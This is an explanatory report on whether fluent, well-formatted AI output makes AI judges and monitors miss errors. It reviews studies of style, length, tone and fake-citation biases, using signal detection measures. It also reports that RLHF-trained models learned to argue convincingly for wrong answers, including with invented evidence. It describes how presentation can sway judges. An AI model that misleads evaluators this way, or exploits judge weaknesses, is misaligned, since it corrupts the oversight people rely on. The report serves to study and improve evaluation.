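# Whether fluent, well-organised AI text hides errors from AI judges and monitors

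## Surface coherence, AI judges and AI monitors

AI models now do much of the checking of other models' work. They grade test answers, score drafts during training, look for mistakes in code and scientific papers, and read AI agents' logs for signs of error or misconduct. People tend to miss errors in fluent, orderly text, and researchers have been testing whether AI models do too.

*Vibe physics*, a March 2026 account by the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz, shows the kind of error at issue. Schwartz steered Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, through a calculation about the debris of particle collisions. After three days the model had produced a professional-looking 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. Schwartz read it closely, found a string of errors and had the model correct them. The revised draft still had a wrong formula near its beginning, and every later result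 depended on it. The model had copied the formula from a different physical system without adapting it. Although this is his specialty, Schwartz "didn't spot it right away" and needed hours to confirm the problem. The model never found it unaided. Later he had models from two other companies check the detailed calculations too, and in a few places all three models missed terms.

So an expert with hours to spare caught the error. Who would have noticed otherwise?

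On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that human attention cannot keep up with releases on that scale. Their essay is a polemic that calls the release industrial pollution, but a reader can accept the argument about scale without sharing the tone. If experts cannot read everything, either much of it goes unread or machines read it.

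### What the readers do

Surface coherence means the fluency, orderly structure, confident tone and apparent completeness that a reader can see in a text without checking its content. Careful writers usually produce it, so it is tempting to treat it as a sign of quality. It is a much weaker sign when the text comes from a language model, which can easily produce it whether or not the content is sound. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "plausible" in much the same way, to describe how an explanation reads rather than whether its claims are true.

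A judge is an AI model that scores an output or chooses the better of two. A monitor is an AI model that reads the transcript of another model's work to find errors or misconduct. The transcript, which some papers call a trajectory, contains the messages an AI agent wrote, the tools it called and the results that came back. Usage varies, and the survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) treats agent monitoring as a kind of judging. This report separates the two because a judge usually reads a finished product, while a monitor reads the whole process behind it, which can be far longer and mostly routine.

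AI judges do much of the grading on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, when answers are too open-ended for an answer key. Their verdicts also serve as rewards in training, as in the experiments in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). A weakness in a training judge is worse than one in a benchmark judge, because training pushes the model towards whatever earns a good verdict. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) list code review, content moderation and compliance review among the jobs that organizations now give to AI checkers.

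Individual researchers use AI readers too. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (2026), the mathematician Alonso Castillo-Ramirez had AI check a few dozen published papers. It flagged mistakes in five, and all five mistakes were real.

The two main formats for judging are single-output (or "pointwise"), where the judge gives one output a score or verdict, and pairwise, where it picks the better of two outputs. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), pairwise judging is central to collecting preferences for training, while single-output scoring matters most when the goal is an absolute grade, as in marking student work against a rubric. Either kind of judge may also get a reference answer, a known correct answer to compare with. This helps with school exercises, but a reference answer is usually not available for a new physics calculation.

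How much a judge should reward clear writing depends on the wording of its task. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the judge give a response a single score from 1 to 10 for "helpfulness, accuracy, and clarity". A judge that follows this prompt should give some credit for clear writing, so a higher score for a clearer text is not by itself a mistake. It becomes a mistake when the credit for clarity lets a response with a decisive error pass.

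A judge makes a false acceptance when it passes an output that contains a decisive error, and a false rejection when it flags a sound output. The two need to be counted separately. Castillo-Ramirez confirmed every flag, so the check produced no false rejections, but that doesn't show how many errors went unnoticed in the other papers. Counting false acceptances requires knowing beforehand where the errors are.

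### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

Suppose a judge reads 100 sound outputs and 100 flawed ones (these numbers are invented). It accepts 80 of the sound outputs and 20 of the flawed ones. Someone then smooths the prose of all 200 texts and adds headings and a confident summary to each, without changing the content. The judge now accepts 93 of the sound outputs and 41 of the flawed ones.

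False acceptances have doubled because the judge has become readier to accept all work, sound or flawed. It still distinguishes the two as well as it did before, so the increase isn't evidence that polished writing hides errors from it.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, precisely defines a judge's discrimination and acceptance threshold. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard account, which applies directly to AI judges. Each output gives the judge some impression of quality. Sound outputs give better impressions on average, but impressions vary, so those of sound and flawed outputs form two overlapping bell curves. Discrimination is the distance between the peaks of the curves. The acceptance threshold is the level of apparent quality above which the judge accepts an output.

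Let H be the share of sound outputs that the judge accepts and F the share of flawed outputs that it accepts. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

where d′ ("d-prime") measures discrimination and c measures the threshold. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.80) is 0.842, because 80% of a normal distribution lies below the point 0.842 standard deviations above its mean. A d′ of zero means that the judge cannot tell sound from flawed at all. A c of zero means no lean either way, and a negative c means a lean towards accepting.

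Before the polishing, d′ is 0.842 − (−0.842), or about 1.68, and c is zero. After it, d′ is 1.476 − (−0.228), or about 1.70, and c is about −0.62. Discrimination has barely changed, but the threshold has dropped. By contrast, a judge that accepts 65 sound outputs and 35 flawed ones has no bias toward accepting or rejecting, but it has lost more than half of its discrimination.

| Invented judge | Sound accepted | Flawed accepted | Correct verdicts | d′ | c |
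|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before polishing | 80 | 20 | 80% | 1.68 | 0 |
| After polishing: lower threshold | 93 | 41 | 76% | 1.70 | −0.62 |
| Lost discrimination | 65 | 35 | 65% | 0.77 | 0 |

The difference matters most when repairing the judge. If its threshold has dropped, raising it fixes the problem, and the judge still passes about 81 of the 100 sound outputs once false acceptances are back down to 20. A judge that has lost discrimination passes only about 47 at the same level of false acceptances, and no change of threshold can restore its ability to tell sound outputs from flawed ones. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) makes the general point that two language models can discriminate equally well but apply very different criteria, and so need different remedies.

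Accuracy alone doesn't show any of this, and it can even rise while the judge accepts more flawed outputs. In a batch of 90 sound outputs and 10 flawed ones, the polishing would raise the judge's accuracy from 80% to about 90% while doubling its false acceptance rate. A test made up only of flawed outputs would also miss the difference, because it would show false acceptances rising from 20 to 41 in one case and from 20 to 35 in the other without showing that the causes differ.

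Stanislaw and Todorov note that factory quality-control inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because they become less ready to call an item faulty rather than because their attention fails. A similar decline in an AI monitor reading a long transcript could have the same cause, but it need not.

Pairwise judging has no threshold, since the judge only has to say which output looks better. On the same theory, a judge with a d′ of 1.68 on single outputs should pick the sound output over the flawed one about 88% of the time. Polishing both texts equally barely changes this figure, but polishing only the flawed one, by as much as in the example, lowers it to about 78%. Pairwise judging therefore does not protect against surface coherence when one text has more of it than the other.

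The formulas cleanly separate discrimination from threshold only if both bell curves are normal and equally wide. Researchers can test that assumption with graded ratings, but not with a single pair of acceptance rates. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% give infinite values of z, so researchers adjust them slightly before calculating. The sign of c depends on what counts as a "yes". Cai and colleagues count acceptance, as the formulas above do, so a lower c means the judge accepts more readily. Chen and colleagues count rejection, so a lower c means the judge is more suspicious.

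### Persuasion and loss through length

An AI reader could miss the wrong formula in a draft like Schwartz's for two different reasons. It might judge everything in the draft less strictly, including the formula, because the draft looks like good physics. Or it might never properly check the formula, which is one line in 20 pages. The second problem comes from the draft's length and would affect a poorly presented draft of the same length just as much.

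Ordinary AI output tends to be both long and polished, so separating the effects of length and polish requires experiments that change one thing at a time.

A first test is to change only the presentation of a text, keeping its content and length fixed. If polish persuades the judge, it should accept more of the polished texts, sound and flawed alike, because its threshold for acceptance has dropped. If the judge misses errors only because they get lost in long texts, its verdicts should barely change, since the errors are as hard to find as before. Style bias is a change in verdict caused by format, tone or wording when the content is the same. It may also reduce discrimination, the judge's ability to tell sound texts from flawed ones, if polish helps flawed texts more than sound ones, which perhaps look fine already.

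A further test would keep the style plain and surround the same error with more correct, unremarkable material. If length makes judges miss errors, more flawed outputs should pass. But length can also persuade, since a longer text may look more thorough. A change in verdict caused by length alone is length bias, whether it favours longer or shorter text, and it doesn't show that the judge overlooked anything.

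The acceptance rate for sound outputs largely shows whether padding persuades the judge or only hides errors. Persuasion should raise that rate along with the rate for flawed outputs, while hiding errors should leave it unchanged or lower it. Suppose a judge goes from accepting 80% of sound outputs and 20% of flawed ones to accepting 80% and 50%. Its discrimination halves, with d′ falling to 0.84. Its c also moves, from 0 to −0.42, although the judge demands as much apparent quality as before, because c is measured from the midpoint between the two curves and that midpoint has moved. A shift in c alone is therefore weak evidence of persuasion, so both acceptance rates need to be reported.

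Another test is to show the judge only the passage with the error, keeping its polished style. The judge should now catch the error if it had missed it because the full text was long, but should still miss it if the presentation was the cause. The test is imperfect because isolating the passage also narrows down where the error is and may remove context needed to check it.

It also helps to ask the judge to name the earliest wrong step in a chain of reasoning or actions, which is called first-error localization. A verdict alone doesn't show whether a judge that passed a flawed output missed the wrong step or saw it and thought it minor. If the judge names the right step and still accepts the output, length did not hide the error. A verdict alone also doesn't show whether a judge rejected a flawed output because of the flaw or for an unrelated reason.

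A polished or detailed text might make an AI reader too skeptical, whereas the concern so far has been that it makes the reader too trusting. Chen and colleagues call this over-skepticism and contrast it with the more familiar worry about gullibility. A detailed account of how a model reached its answer contains more claims to verify, and a reader that treats unconfirmed claims as wrong will reject more work as the detail increases, including some that is correct.

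In the invented example, such a judge might accept 59 of 100 sound outputs and only 7 of 100 flawed ones. Its d′ is again about 1.70, but c is now +0.62, compared with −0.62 for the judge after polishing. Both judges give 76% correct verdicts, but they tend toward opposite errors. The suspicious judge rejects 41 of the sound outputs, and a team that has to recheck all of those saves little labor. A test containing only flawed outputs would show only the improvement, a drop in false acceptances from 20 to 7.

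## People and models tested on the same flawed texts

A finding that AI judges miss many errors means little without knowing how many errors people miss. One well-known measurement of this is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a standard way to train language models. People rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and training pushes the first model towards outputs the reward model scores highly. If people give high ratings to arguments that merely sound right, the first model may learn to produce such arguments.

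The study had two tasks. In the reading task, 35 evaluators each got a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They came from the freelancing site Upwork, and most were teachers, writers, editors or students. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests.

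RLHF barely changed how often the model was right, but people accepted many more of its wrong outputs. On the reading task, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built for the task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with a general one. On programming it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. These figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become lazier.

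Only the result on the reading task concerns surface coherence. Before training, the model sometimes defended one answer and then argued for the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and the evidence it invented was more convincing. But its programs became harder to read. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic relied on a few simple tests, which the wrong programs passed.

Later work has cast doubt on whether ordinary training has this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code for the reading task. They found that the reward model was never given the passage, and that the model in training was given only the start of it. In about 86–88% of cases that was too little to determine the answer, so the model could learn to sound right but had no way to learn to answer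 correctly.

Chandna and colleagues then retrained with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though the original effect did not return. They corrected only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human evaluation. Wen's team told them it had limited the information on purpose, because human evaluation in practice has similar limits.

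The critique is about how the model came to produce misleading arguments, so it does not affect the measurements of human readers. People who had the passage in front of them still accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers that the trained models argued for. Separately, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised evaluators' satisfaction and, on one of the paper's benchmarks, the frequency of misleading language such as empty rhetoric and unverified claims.

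*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides a more recent human baseline. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed some of them with an AI assistant. The researchers instructed some assistants to always argue for the right answer and others to always argue for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Participants evidently could not tell from the conversations alone which assistant to trust.

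Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, conclude that people recognize fewer errors as answers become more fluent and plausible. Three evaluators, all academic researchers on the team, judged chatbot answers over three rounds. The last round used trap questions about things that did not exist. Asked about a supposed UNESCO charter on AI education, Gemini correctly replied that it didn't exist but then listed the changes UNESCO had made in the field, and none of the evaluators objected.

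That conclusion is the researchers' interpretation of scores and comments. They did not measure how often evaluators recognised errors. The questions and scoring forms changed between rounds, and the evaluators reported being overwhelmed by the work. The study also cannot separate the effect of polish from that of length, because evaluators gave credit for dense answers with many references, and answers to the same question could range from 386 to 1,551 words.

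Well-written text can mislead experts at first, too. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), AI models wrote legal judgments for a Polish qualifying exam. The judgments read like professional documents, and the exam's human jury at first had the impression that they were legally valid, although some cited statutes that do not exist.

### Wrong answers against short or ungrammatical ones

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) is an early direct comparison of people and AI judges. For each of 40 general questions, GPT-4 wrote six versions of an answer: one correct, three with factual errors of increasing seriousness, one with spelling mistakes and one with bad grammar. It wrote each version at two lengths, about 50 and 100 words, and the researchers checked and edited them by hand. The minor factual errors were mostly invented names or wrong numbers. The major ones were obvious, such as a recommendation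 to drink ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress.

Judges saw two versions at a time and chose the better one or declared a tie. The crowd judges were 377 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The "experts" were 20 people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries. They were not specialists in the subjects of the questions, and they judged only a sample of 200 of the 5,280 pairs. The AI judges were GPT-4 and Claude-1.

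Wu and Aji summarized the choices as Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Ratings start at 1,000, and the gap between two ratings predicts how often the higher-rated version beats the other. It wins about 64% of the time with a gap of 100 points and about 91% with a gap of 400.

| Version of the answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
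| Several minor factual errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |

The paper's headline finding, that factual errors lower an answer's rating less than brevity or bad grammar, holds for the crowd but not for the experts. The crowd rated even answers with major errors above the short ones and the ungrammatical ones, while the experts ranked answers with major errors last among these five versions. The two AI judges fell in between. They rated answers with major errors in good English above correct answers in bad English, but below short correct answers. They also preferred a long answer with several minor errors to a short correct one.

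When the wrong answer was as long and as grammatical as the correct one, the AI judges did much better than the crowd. The ratings imply that GPT-4 would prefer the correct answer to the one with major errors about 97% of the time, counting a tie as half. The figure is about 88% for Claude-1, 83% for the experts and 59% for the crowd.

GPT-4's written reasons show that it sometimes preferred a long answer with major errors to a short correct one even though it had noticed the errors. This was partly because the researchers had told judges to consider the level of detail as well as accuracy. When the researchers asked about accuracy alone, GPT-4 rated the short correct answers well above the long ones with several minor errors, at 1158 against 993. The crowd still rated short correct answers about the same as short answers with major errors, at 963 against 955.

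People and models judging the same pairs of answers agreed little more often than chance would predict. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was between 0.09 and 0.14 for each pairing of a model with a group of people, compared with 0.51 between GPT-4 and Claude-1.

The low agreement between people and models doesn't show a difference specific to human and AI readers, because the crowd and the experts agreed just as little, with a kappa of 0.08. People also declared more ties than the models did, which by itself tends to reduce agreement. Kappa covers every choice, including choices between two correct answers, so it doesn't show whether people and models missed the same errors. Wu and Aji's paper appeared at a conference in 2025, but its AI judges date from 2023, so its results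 don't describe current models.

*Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, a 2024 study led by Guiming Hardy Chen, added fake references and rich formatting to answers and found that both changes could sway people and models, to varying degrees. Like most such studies, it compared how often each group was swayed. Similar rates would not mean that the same answers had misled both groups.

### Omissions, contradictions and invented content

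Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, gave people and models the same flawed explanations. Each explanation accompanied a picture and a short description of a social situation, and led step by step to a verdict on whether the behavior was morally acceptable. The researchers started with sound explanations and put one kind of error into most of them. They deleted a step that the verdict depended on, rewrote a step so that it contradicted an earlier one, or invented a plausible detail that neither the picture nor the description supported.

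Reviewers found that 97.5% of a sample of 120 flawed explanations were still coherent after the edits. The explanations were short, so length is unlikely to explain why readers missed errors in them.

Each of 800 crowd workers read one explanation and said whether its reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They flagged 69.0% of the contradictions and 66.3% of the invented content, but only 39.4% of the omissions. They also flagged 15.5% of the sound explanations.

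The paper's 2026 revision tests six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Depending on the model, they caught 70–94% of the contradictions, 50–88% of the invented content and 30–68% of the omissions. The paper says the models answered the same general question as the crowd workers, but it also says the models had to name the type of error.

People and models both found omissions hardest to spot. The study can't show whether they missed the same omissions, because each explanation had only about one human reader, and one person's yes or no doesn't show how hard people in general would find it.

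There is better evidence that a model misses the same items repeatedly. Park and colleagues ran the model check five times on 50 explanations of each kind. It caught every contradiction every time and caught invented content in 95.6% of runs, but it caught omissions in only 28.4%. If every omission had been equally hard to catch, five independent runs at that rate would have caught about 81% of them at least once. The five runs caught only 42%, so rerunning the same check still missed more than half of the omissions.

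But failing to flag an omission isn't always a mistake. People routinely leave out steps they expect a reader to fill in, and the paper concedes that participants may have considered some missing steps too obvious to mention. Contradictions and invented details aren't ambiguous in this way. Part of the gap between error types may therefore reflect disagreement about what counts as an error.

The wording of the question strongly affected the model results. In a separate test, the researchers gave an AI judge three prompts. The first, a general prompt, asked only whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, as the crowd workers' question did. The second defined the three error types, and the third also told the judge to check for a missing premise. The table shows the percentage of explanations flagged.

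| Explanation | People, general question | AI judge, general question | AI judge, error types defined | AI judge, told to check for missing premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5 | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Omission | 39.4 | 31 | 79 | 90 |
| Contradiction | 69.0 | 75 | 98 | 82 |
| Invented content | 66.3 | 82 | 99 | 80 |

These rates give a rough estimate of d′, the measure of discrimination from signal detection theory. With the general question, people and the AI judge distinguished contradictions from sound reasoning about equally well, each with a d′ of about 1.5. The judge did better than people on invented content (1.76 against 1.44) and worse on omissions (0.35 against 0.75).

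Defining the error types raised the judge's d′ on omissions to about 1.65 without adding false alarms. When told to check for missing premises, the judge caught even more omissions, but it now flagged half of the sound explanations, so d′ fell to about 1.28. It caught more omissions because it flagged explanations more readily, and it had become worse at telling explanations with omissions from sound ones. It also caught fewer contradictions and less invented content than with the definitions alone.

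The judge's high scores with definitions probably overstate its ability. While building the test, the researchers had GPT-5.2 screen the explanations against the same three error types and redid any that failed. A judge working from those definitions was partly repeating a check that the explanations had already passed. The people never got the definitions, so the study doesn't show how much the definitions would have helped them.

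Park and colleagues also varied how confident the explanations sounded by swapping words such as "might" for words such as "definitely". People flagged 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. These figures apparently include sound explanations as well as flawed ones, because they average 46%, while people flagged about 58% of the flawed explanations overall. The results therefore show that people object less to confident text, but not that they become worse at telling sound reasoning from flawed, so they don't establish the paper's claim that confident wording suppresses error detection. The tone comparison covers only people, not models.

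The verdict at the end of an explanation affected what people flagged more than the explanation's tone did. When the verdict matched the answer in the benchmark the scenarios came from, people flagged 31% of the omissions and 4% of the sound explanations. When it didn't match, they flagged 48% of the omissions and 27% of the sound explanations. They also flagged contradictions and invented content more often. People seem to have been more willing to report an error when they disagreed with the conclusion, though reasoning that ends in the wrong verdict arguably does contain an error.

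AI reviewers also missed omissions in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026). Of 100 errors planted in psychology papers, seven were missed by every AI system, and all seven were omissions. The test included no human readers for comparison.

*PersEvalBench* (2026) tested both people and AI judges on whether a response makes appropriate use of what is known about the user. Its results suggest that people don't always find missing content as hard to detect as the models do. On the same 100 scenarios, two human annotators each recognized 94.4% of the responses that used too little of this information, while the best AI judge recognized 63.9%. Across the whole benchmark, AI judges said that 26.6% of such responses used too much of it.

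## Tests that change length, format or tone and keep the content

Wu and Aji's judges had to weigh accuracy against length and grammar. Many later tests hold accuracy constant by showing a judge two versions of an answer that differ only in format, length or tone. An unbiased judge should call a tie, or pick each kind of version about half the time if it has to choose. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) applies the same test to single-output judging, where the average score should be the same for both kinds.

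### Markdown and plain prose

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models as judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. The tests ran between April and June 2025, so the models are well behind current ones. The judges compared pairs of answers to 50 questions on mathematics, coding, general facts, creative writing and following instructions. In each pair, one answer was in plain prose and the other had the same content in markdown, a simple notation for headings, bullet points and bold type. The judges saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

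The study summarizes the verdicts in a signed bias score:

b = P(prefers target) − P(prefers other)

The target is the version that the suspected bias would favor, here the one in markdown. If a judge chose markdown in 80 of 100 comparisons, chose prose in 12 and called 8 ties, the score b would be 0.80 − 0.12, or +0.68. The score runs from −1 to +1. Zero means no overall preference, whether the judge called ties or chose each version equally often.

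All five judges leaned towards markdown, four of them strongly. The table also includes results from two tests of length and from a small sample that people also judged.

| Judge | Markdown bias | Chose markdown in the 30-pair sample | Length bias | Preferred a complete answer to a cut one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 97% | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 90% | +0.24 | 100% |
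| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 83% | −0.12 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | 73% | +0.44 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 53% | −0.04 | 96% |

The preference for markdown depended on the subject. On mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time. On creative writing, Gemini's score fell to +0.25 and Claude's to zero. Headings and lists can make a calculation easier to follow, so some of the preference may be a reasonable one for readable answers.

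Soumik and a volunteer each picked the version they would rather read and use in the same 30 pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average (63% for one, 50% for the other), while four of the five AI judges chose it 73–97% of the time on the same pairs. The study excluded a second volunteer, who had picked the first answer shown in all 30 pairs.

The human sample was only two people, one of whom designed the study. They agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, about what chance would produce, so the choice apparently mattered little to them. People who barely care will choose almost at random, while a model with a faint but steady preference will choose the same way every time. The gap between 57% and 97% is therefore good evidence that the judges' preference is steadier than people's, but much weaker evidence that the preference is strong.

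### Longer and shorter versions

In the main length test, Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded short answers under instructions to elaborate without adding new facts, which raised the average length from 64 to 178 words. Three judges preferred the longer answers, GPT-4o had almost no preference, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter ones. Claude's score of −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs out of 50, which is weak evidence that it prefers shorter answers. In 16 of the pairs, the "expanded" answer was actually shorter than the original. Soumik scored the verdicts by actual length, so in those pairs a vote for the longer answer was a vote for the original.

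Judges may prefer longer answers because they are more thorough. As a control, the study cut each of 25 detailed answers, which averaged 485 words, to about 40% of its length. The judges preferred the complete version 88–100% of the time.

According to the abstract, this control shows that the preferences in the first test "cannot be reduced to length-only effects". That doesn't follow for Llama and the two Gemini models, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would score 100% on the control. The result is informative only for Claude and GPT-4o. They didn't favor length in the first test but chose the longer answer when it was the complete one, so they were evidently responding to something other than length.

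The paper's list of main claims states that all five models preferred shorter answers, but its abstract and detailed results give the mixed picture described above. The claim is probably left over from an earlier version of the analysis that did not separate the effect of an answer's length from the effect of its position.

A better control is to make the longer answer the worse one. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) padded good answers with repeated sentences and asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, to choose between the padded and original versions. It chose the padded version 7.5% of the time in English and 25% in Hindi. These figures are rough because the test used only ten source texts per language, but they suggest that padding this crude usually fails to mislead even a small model.

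Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no sign of length bias in 21 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. They used 2,391 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers with human preferences. For each judge, they calculated the correlation between its verdicts and the difference in length between the two answers. The highest correlation was 0.010, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Llama 3.3-70B, which had the strongest length bias in Soumik's test, had a correlation of 0.001.

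Both results can be right, because Norman and colleagues used ordinary answers that differed in quality as well as length. If the better answers tend to be longer, a good judge's verdicts should correlate with length, and a correlation of zero would suggest that the judge penalises long answers. A judge that favours long answers could also show a correlation of zero if those answers tend to be worse. A raw correlation therefore can't show whether a judge gives length too much weight, though some leaderboards correct for length statistically. The researchers warn against concluding that the problem is solved. They used one prompt and one measure of length bias, and they switched off the reasoning that several of the models normally do before answering.

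The two studies also differ on whether the order of the answers biases Gemini 2.5 Flash. Soumik found almost no bias towards either position, but gave the judge two identical answers, which are easy to recognize as a tie. Norman and colleagues used ordinary answers, and the judge chose the answer in one position about 62.5% of the time. Testing with identical answers can miss a bias that affects real comparisons.

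### Prompts meant to reduce bias

Soumik also compared nine ways of running a judge, including a plain baseline prompt. One prompted the judge to analyze the answers step by step before giving a verdict. A "combined" method added a scoring rubric to the step-by-step prompt and ran it twice with the answers in opposite orders. If the two verdicts differed, the result was a tie.

The two main tests used 400 pairs of answers from MT-Bench and 200 from LLMBar. In each LLMBar pair, one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. The table gives the percentage of the judge's verdicts that matched people's preferences on MT-Bench and the correct choice on LLMBar.

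| Judge | MT-Bench: baseline | MT-Bench: step by step | MT-Bench: combined | LLMBar: baseline | LLMBar: step by step | LLMBar: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 76.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 81.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0 | 66.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
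| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 76.4 | 65.3 |

The combined method did best on MT-Bench for four of the five judges, though GPT-4o's gain was tiny. On LLMBar, it made three of the judges worse than the baseline. The rule about ties helps explain the difference, because people called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, so a judge that turns its inconsistent verdicts into ties will often agree with people. On LLMBar, one answer is always better, so a tie is always wrong.

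LLMBar is the more relevant test of whether judges catch bad answers that look good. On LLMBar, the step-by-step prompt matched or beat the baseline for every judge. Claude Sonnet 4 improved the most, from 74% to 87%.

The gains on MT-Bench didn't depend on removing the preference for markdown. The combined method raised Claude's agreement with people by 11.5 percentage points, even though Claude's markdown bias went from +0.68 to +0.73. The step-by-step prompt lowered markdown bias from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude and from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it also moved some judges towards longer answers, raising length bias from −0.04 to +0.26 for GPT-4o and from −0.12 to +0.06 for Claude. No method reduced length bias in all the judges.

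The paper's abstract reports three statistically reliable gains on MT-Bench, but its list of claims reports two. Both counts use a stricter standard of significance because, with 20 comparisons, a few may look significant by chance. The published figures show that three gains meet this standard in the paper's main regression and two in a simpler test, which explains the difference. Both counts include the combined method's gains for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

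### Emotional tone, citations and padding

CALM, a benchmark that Jiayi Ye and colleagues published in 2025, tests AI judges for twelve biases. Unlike the markdown pairs, each of its pairs has one answer that is supposed to be better. The test records the judge's verdict on the original pair, then checks whether the verdict changes after one change that shouldn't matter, such as swapping the answers' positions or adding a fake citation to one of them.

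*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, October 2026) reran nine of CALM's tests and added three. It mainly tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. Emotional tone and the order of the answers biased all eight. For comparison, it ran the same prompts on seven ordinary language models: two from 2024 (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) and five from 2026 (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B).

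Models can give different verdicts when they get the same prompt twice, so an edit to the prompt doesn't always cause the change in verdict that follows it. The researchers therefore sent each original prompt twice and calculated an "excess", the share of verdicts that changed after the edit minus the share that changed on repetition.

Suppose a judge changes 10 of 100 verdicts when the prompts are simply repeated, and 26 when a fake citation is present. The excess is 16 per 100, but the citation's true effect may be a little larger. If the citation changes 20 verdicts, random variation will reverse about 2 of those and change about 8 of the other 80, which gives the observed 26. The excess can therefore understate an edit's effect, but apart from sampling error it shouldn't overstate it. Unlike the bias score, the excess doesn't show whether the edit made the verdicts more or less favourable.

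| Change | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers swap places | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 |
| Padding in the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Padding in the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 |
| Emotional tone in either answer | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 |
| Fake citation in the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9 to 32 |
| Fake citation in the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 |

Answer order barely affected the 2026 judges, though it had strongly affected both older models. The prompt instructed every judge to ignore order and length, so the change may partly reflect newer models following that instruction better. The prompt didn't mention tone or citations, and these swayed the newer judges at least as much as the older ones.

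GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured answers with padding and fake citations, which fits the concern that persuasive presentation sways judges. The 2026 judges penalised both, as well as emotional tone. Padding the better answer lowered the median 2026 judge's accuracy from 97% to 85%. Padding the worse answer, as CALM does, made almost no difference, so a benchmark that pads only the worse answer would make these judges look unbiased.

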